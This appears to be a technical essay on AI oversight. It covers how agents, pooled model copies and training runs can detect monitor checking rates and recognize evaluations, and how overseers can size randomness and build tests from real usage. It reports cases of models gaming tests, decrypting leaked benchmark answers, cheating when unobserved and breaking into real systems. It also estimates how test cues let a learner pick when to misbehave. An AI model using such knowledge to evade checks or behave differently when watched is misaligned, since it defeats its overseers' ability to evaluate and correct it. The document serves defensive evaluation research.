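A typical task for an AI agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. In each call the agent runs a command, edits a file or sends a request over a network. If a monitor visibly allows, blocks or questions each call, the agent gets hundreds of observations in one task. If the monitor silently records calls, the agent gets no observations until someone acts on the record.

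Memory multiplies this budget by the number of tasks the agent remembers, and pooling multiplies it by the number of copies. To share what they see, copies of a model need a common place to write and read, such as a shared log, a code repository or the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information online. The test's answers had leaked into papers, blog posts and GitHub issues that a model could find during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. The paper also describes contamination that passes between agents.

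One published description in the training data can reveal an overseer's whole policy or the design of a hidden test without the learner observing anything, though it can't reveal future random draws. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering such details out of the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how one training algorithm reinforces different behaviours. Filtering is feasible, but Cam says the case for it still rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. An overseer can use a filter as an extra layer of protection but, by Kerckhoffs's principle, shouldn't depend on it.

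The last channel is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The training process itself can be the learner. Suppose a grader checks 10% of one kind of task and 5% of another. In the running example, abuse then has an average payoff of zero on the first kind and 0.5g on the second. Training therefore reinforces abuse on the second kind, even if the model never reasons about graders.

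Developers generate enough data for this to matter. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, reinforcement learning environments, subagents and other sources while looking for security incidents, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A training run of 10 million episodes would be only about 2% of that total, though the total isn't the size of one run.

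The table estimates roughly how many observations each channel allows. Only "hundreds of tool calls" comes from a source. The exact figure of 500 and the numbers of tasks, copies and episodes are illustrative. The last column shows how far the checking rate must be from 10% for the difference to equal two standard errors, which is 0.6/√n after n observations.

| Channel | Observations | Departure from 10% that stands out |
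|---|---|---|
| One task | 500 | 2.7 percentage points |
| Memory of 100 tasks | 50,000 | 0.27 points |
| 10,000 copies, one task each | 5 million | 0.027 points |
| Training run, one score per episode | 10 million | 0.019 points |
| Published description | None needed | Whatever the description reveals |

A single agent would probably not notice that the overseer checks one kind of task 9% of the time instead of 10%. A training run could detect a gap fifty times smaller if every episode gave evidence about the same kind of task. Reinforcement learning uses data less efficiently than a statistician would, so the smallest gap it can detect in practice is larger.

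Training can also teach a general habit of looking for the grader. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined its o3 model at successive stages of capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model reasoned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. Reasoning about scoring or monitoring in general also increased, on both alignment and capabilities tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in one test the habit grew while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

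Some models use this channel deliberately. *Update-Aware Reasoning in an Internal OpenAI Model* reports that a model in training sometimes considered how its actions might shape later models. It also used its own behaviour as evidence of what training had rewarded.

### How well models recognize tests

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

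Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

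The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts differ and Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. Asking every model the same questions understated some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. Every judge found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. When a model appears to recognize a test, it may therefore sometimes be recognizing a writing style.

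Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT traffic. The tests included private ones that the model could not have memorized. Its reasoning referred to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model informally or asking for help with school assignments.

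Direct questions can overstate what a model notices unprompted, while reading its reasoning can understate it, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models. A linear classifier could use that activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use.

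*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the newest figures. Investigators used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states in audit transcripts, and a judge scored what they found from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice.

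| Source | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues | Nine models classify 1,000 transcripts | AUROC of 0.5 by guessing | Up to 0.83 overall, 0.95 for agents |
| Li and colleagues | 12 models classify 746 transcripts | AUROC of 0.5 by guessing | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2 labels conversations | Calls 5.38% of real traffic a test | Calls 98.9–100% of tests a test |
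| cheema | Judge rates Mythos 5.2's internal states in audits | 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models | 43% score 6 or more |

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognizing a test and changing behavior in response as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which one was measured.

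The most direct experiments involve editing a model's reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes two. The model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed passages in which it noted that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was statistically clear but far from total, perhaps because a model can still recognize a test after the visible words are removed.

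Telling a model that it is being tested has had uneven results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offers an easy way to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested the added line on only this task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing, and calls the result tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, which suggests that it had learned to recognize traps more than to stop cheating.

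Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, gave agents long tasks containing a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in these tests than in comparable real use. Telling them they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true objective and telling them a false one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrong.

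The two results may be consistent, because the line in the cheating experiment also contained a clue about what the benchmark measured. A learner that detects that it is being tested must still identify which behaviour will pass.

Other evidence suggests that large effects are not yet typical. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. The gap is the difference between how often a model complied when it seemed to be under observation and how often it complied when it didn't. The Sonnet 5 system card describes the behavioural effects seen so far as modest. For Mythos 5.2, the 43% figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticizes the system card for not reporting this.

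An improvement after training is also hard to interpret. On a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, o3's rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in its capabilities training to 0.7% at release. Over the same period, the rate at which it reasoned about graders and monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

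A model that treats tests as free of consequences can also do damage when it mistakes real work for a test. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real systems.

### Effective entropy

Suppose an overseer generates a million tests and mixes them with real tasks, so that one task in ten is a test. Choosing among the tests takes 19.9 bits, but a learner deciding whether it can safely misbehave only has to tell whether a task is a test, and its uncertainty about that is 0.469 bits. If every test asks for a file called solution.py and no real user does, seeing the request reduces that uncertainty to zero. Volkswagen's software could likewise identify every laboratory test because the steering wheel didn't move.

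Effective entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the learner recognizes the cues that tests share:

H(Y | C) = Σ p(c) H(Y | C = c).

C stands for the cues, and Y for what the learner needs to predict. Y is often whether a task is a test, but it can also be which response will pass, and the latter mattered more in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. If all million tests measure whether the learner obeys a warning, it can pass them all by always obeying warnings. This is harmless as long as the tests look like real work, because the learner then has to obey warnings everywhere.

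Most cues are imperfect. The next table uses the rates that Williams and colleagues measured to show how much an imperfect cue can reveal in the running example of 10,000 tasks, with a test in place of each check. The learner is assumed to flag any task that looks like a test, and to abuse a group of tasks only if abuse benefits it on average. The third row uses tests built from real conversations, and GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these as tests.

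| Kind of test | Tests flagged | Real tasks flagged | Chance that an unflagged task is a test | Effective entropy per task, in bits | Learner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognizable cue | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.469 | 0 |
| Traditional tests | 99% | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.146 | 8,426g |
| Built from real conversations | 5.12% | 5.38% | 10.02% | 0.469 | 23g |

With traditional tests, nearly a third of the entropy remains, but the learner still gets 94% of the 9,000g it would gain with perfect foresight. Almost all the remaining uncertainty concerns the 15% of tasks that the learner flags, and it behaves well on those. False alarms make it miss only about one real opportunity in twenty. An overseer should therefore measure the chance of a check on the tasks that look most real, because an average over all tasks can hide a large group on which the learner is unlikely to be checked.

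These gains probably overstate what a working agent could achieve today. The classifier in the study saw a complete transcript and had only one question to answer, while an agent has to decide partway through a task. But a learner can improve its judgement with practice, and one pass through a training run offers plenty of it.

### Tests built from real usage

The most successful way to remove cues so far is to start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a conversation between a user and an earlier model, cut it after a user message, and have a new model write the next reply. The new model receives a real person's request instead of one a test designer invented. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed.

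These simulated conversations resembled real traffic by every measure in the study. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 0.007% of them, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of a set of traditional tests for scheming. It reasoned about graders and oversight in 0.076% of the simulated conversations, 0.12% of the real ones and 61.9% of the traditional tests.

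The simulations also predicted real behaviour better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. In 13 cases, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release. The simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in 7. The size of a change was harder to predict. In GPT-5.4, using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search was 21 times as common as the simulation had predicted.

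Agents are harder to test this way because their tool calls depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a third model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. With the basic simulator, the third model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%. A figure of 50% would mean that the third model could not tell the two apart.

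A better detector might still find a difference. Li and colleagues took real conversations written by one family of models and had another model rewrite up to the last nine messages. Differences due to the original family persisted however many messages were rewritten, and still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in the judges' ratings. A model could therefore detect that it did not write the earlier replies in its conversation. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test, but an outside auditor may not be able to get them. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

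Ordinary conversations also contain few opportunities for serious abuse. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the estimates afterwards. For rarer failures, an overseer still has to create the tempting situation itself, and anything it adds to a real conversation can become a new cue that the conversation is a test.

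### Sizing the randomness for three learners

The earlier formulas can now be combined for a single agent, a group of copies and a training run. The estimates use these assumptions:

- **Observations.** The agent sees 500 decisions in one task and then forgets them. The 10,000 copies see 500 each and share everything. The training run has 10 million episodes, with one decision and one score in each. These figures are illustrative.
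- **Checks.** The overseer checks each decision independently with probability 0.1, as in the running example, and the learner always finds out whether a check took place.
- **Choice of test.** Each decision covers a stretch of work in which the learner makes 40 yes-or-no choices, so it has 2⁴⁰ plans. When the overseer checks, it draws one configuration uniformly from a list that comes within ε = 0.05 of the best possible policy. Both numbers are illustrative.
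- **Computing power.** For the random bits, the learner's computation is unlimited. For the seed, the learner can try at most 2⁸⁰ seeds and has no shortcut.
- **Fixed secret.** A hidden test design that the overseer reuses has 40 bits of min-entropy, and the overseer wants 20 to stay hidden on average. Each yes-or-no result can leak up to one bit, and nothing the learner knows carries over to the next design. The 40 and 20 bits are illustrative.
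- **Recognition.** Checks share no cue that the learner can recognize.

| | One agent without memory | 10,000 copies that pool | Training run of 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 500 | 5 million | 10 million |
| Configurations per decision | 5,546 | 5,546 | 5,546 |
| Random bits without cryptography | 856 | 8.6 million | 17.1 million |
| Seed length with cryptography | 128 bits | 128 bits | 128 bits |
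| Redraw interval for the fixed secret | 20 observations | 20 observations | 20 observations |
| Fixed secrets used | 25 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

The number of configurations comes from ln N / (2ε²) and is the same for all three learners, because each has the same number of plans for one decision. Settling whether to check a decision takes 0.469 random bits. One decision in ten is checked, and picking the configuration for that check takes another 12.4 bits, so the average total is 1.71 bits per decision.

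Even the training run needs only about 2.1 megabytes of entropy. An overseer that can store the transcripts of 10 million episodes can easily store that much, so it has little reason to use less. The 128-bit seed is therefore useful mainly for the coordination and auditing mentioned earlier.

An agent that forgets everything after each task could face the same 856 bits in the next one without gaining an advantage. Reuse stops being safe if the agent starts to keep notes, or if a developer later trains a model on its transcripts. Generating new bits takes almost no effort, so reusing the old ones isn't worth the risk.

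The assumption of 40 choices may be too generous to the overseer for training, because a trained model's plan can depend on anything in the task. We can instead limit the number of plans by counting the possible records of scores. Suppose each episode's score is a single yes or no, and nothing else that reaches the training process depends on the checks. There are then at most 2^(10,000,000) possible records, and at most that many different trained models if everything else is fixed in advance. The same formula gives a list of about 1.4 billion configurations. Drawing one takes 30.4 bits, so the whole run needs about 35 million bits, or 4.4 megabytes. The overseer could easily supply those bits, but it would need a program to generate a list of useful tests that long.

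Fixed secrets are much harder to supply. With 10,000 copies, a secret's 20 observations are used up once 20 copies have each seen one decision, and the training run would use up half a million hidden test designs. If validating each design took 100 known cases of abuse, as in the earlier example, the overseer would need 50 million trials. Releasing one yes-or-no answer for every ten decisions would stretch each secret to 200 decisions and reduce the number of designs to 50,000, but only if the training process can work with delayed and coarser scores. The overseer could also keep some tests out of training and use them rarely, so that they leak less.

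Shared cues can make even this schedule too slow. Suppose a template can produce 2⁴⁰ test designs, but its style and subject narrow them to 2¹⁰ for a learner that recognizes the template. The secret then has 10 bits of effective entropy instead of 40. That is below the 20 bits the overseer wanted to keep hidden, so the redraw rule allows no observations. Drawing another design from the same template would not help, because the learner would recognize that one too.
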